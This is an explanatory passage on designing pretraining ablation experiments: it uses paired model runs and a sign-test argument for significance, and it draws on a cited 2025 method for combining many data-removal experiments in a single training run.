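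Researchers also need several training runs, because two models can differ through chance in training. If each model lacks half of the combinations, a run that is better at everything scores higher on seen and missing combinations alike, so its advantage mostly cancels out when the two are compared. Dai and colleagues compared five pairs of models, and the difference went in the same direction in all five. If removing combinations had no effect, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, which is just below the usual 5% threshold. With four pairs, even a perfect result would have a 1 in 16 chance, which is above the threshold.

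Repeated pretraining is expensive, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes how to combine many pretraining experiments in one run. One of its experiments removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data of a model with a billion parameters. A study of 125 combinations could withhold about 60 from each of two models in the same way, as long as no topic or language lost so much text that the model failed to learn it.
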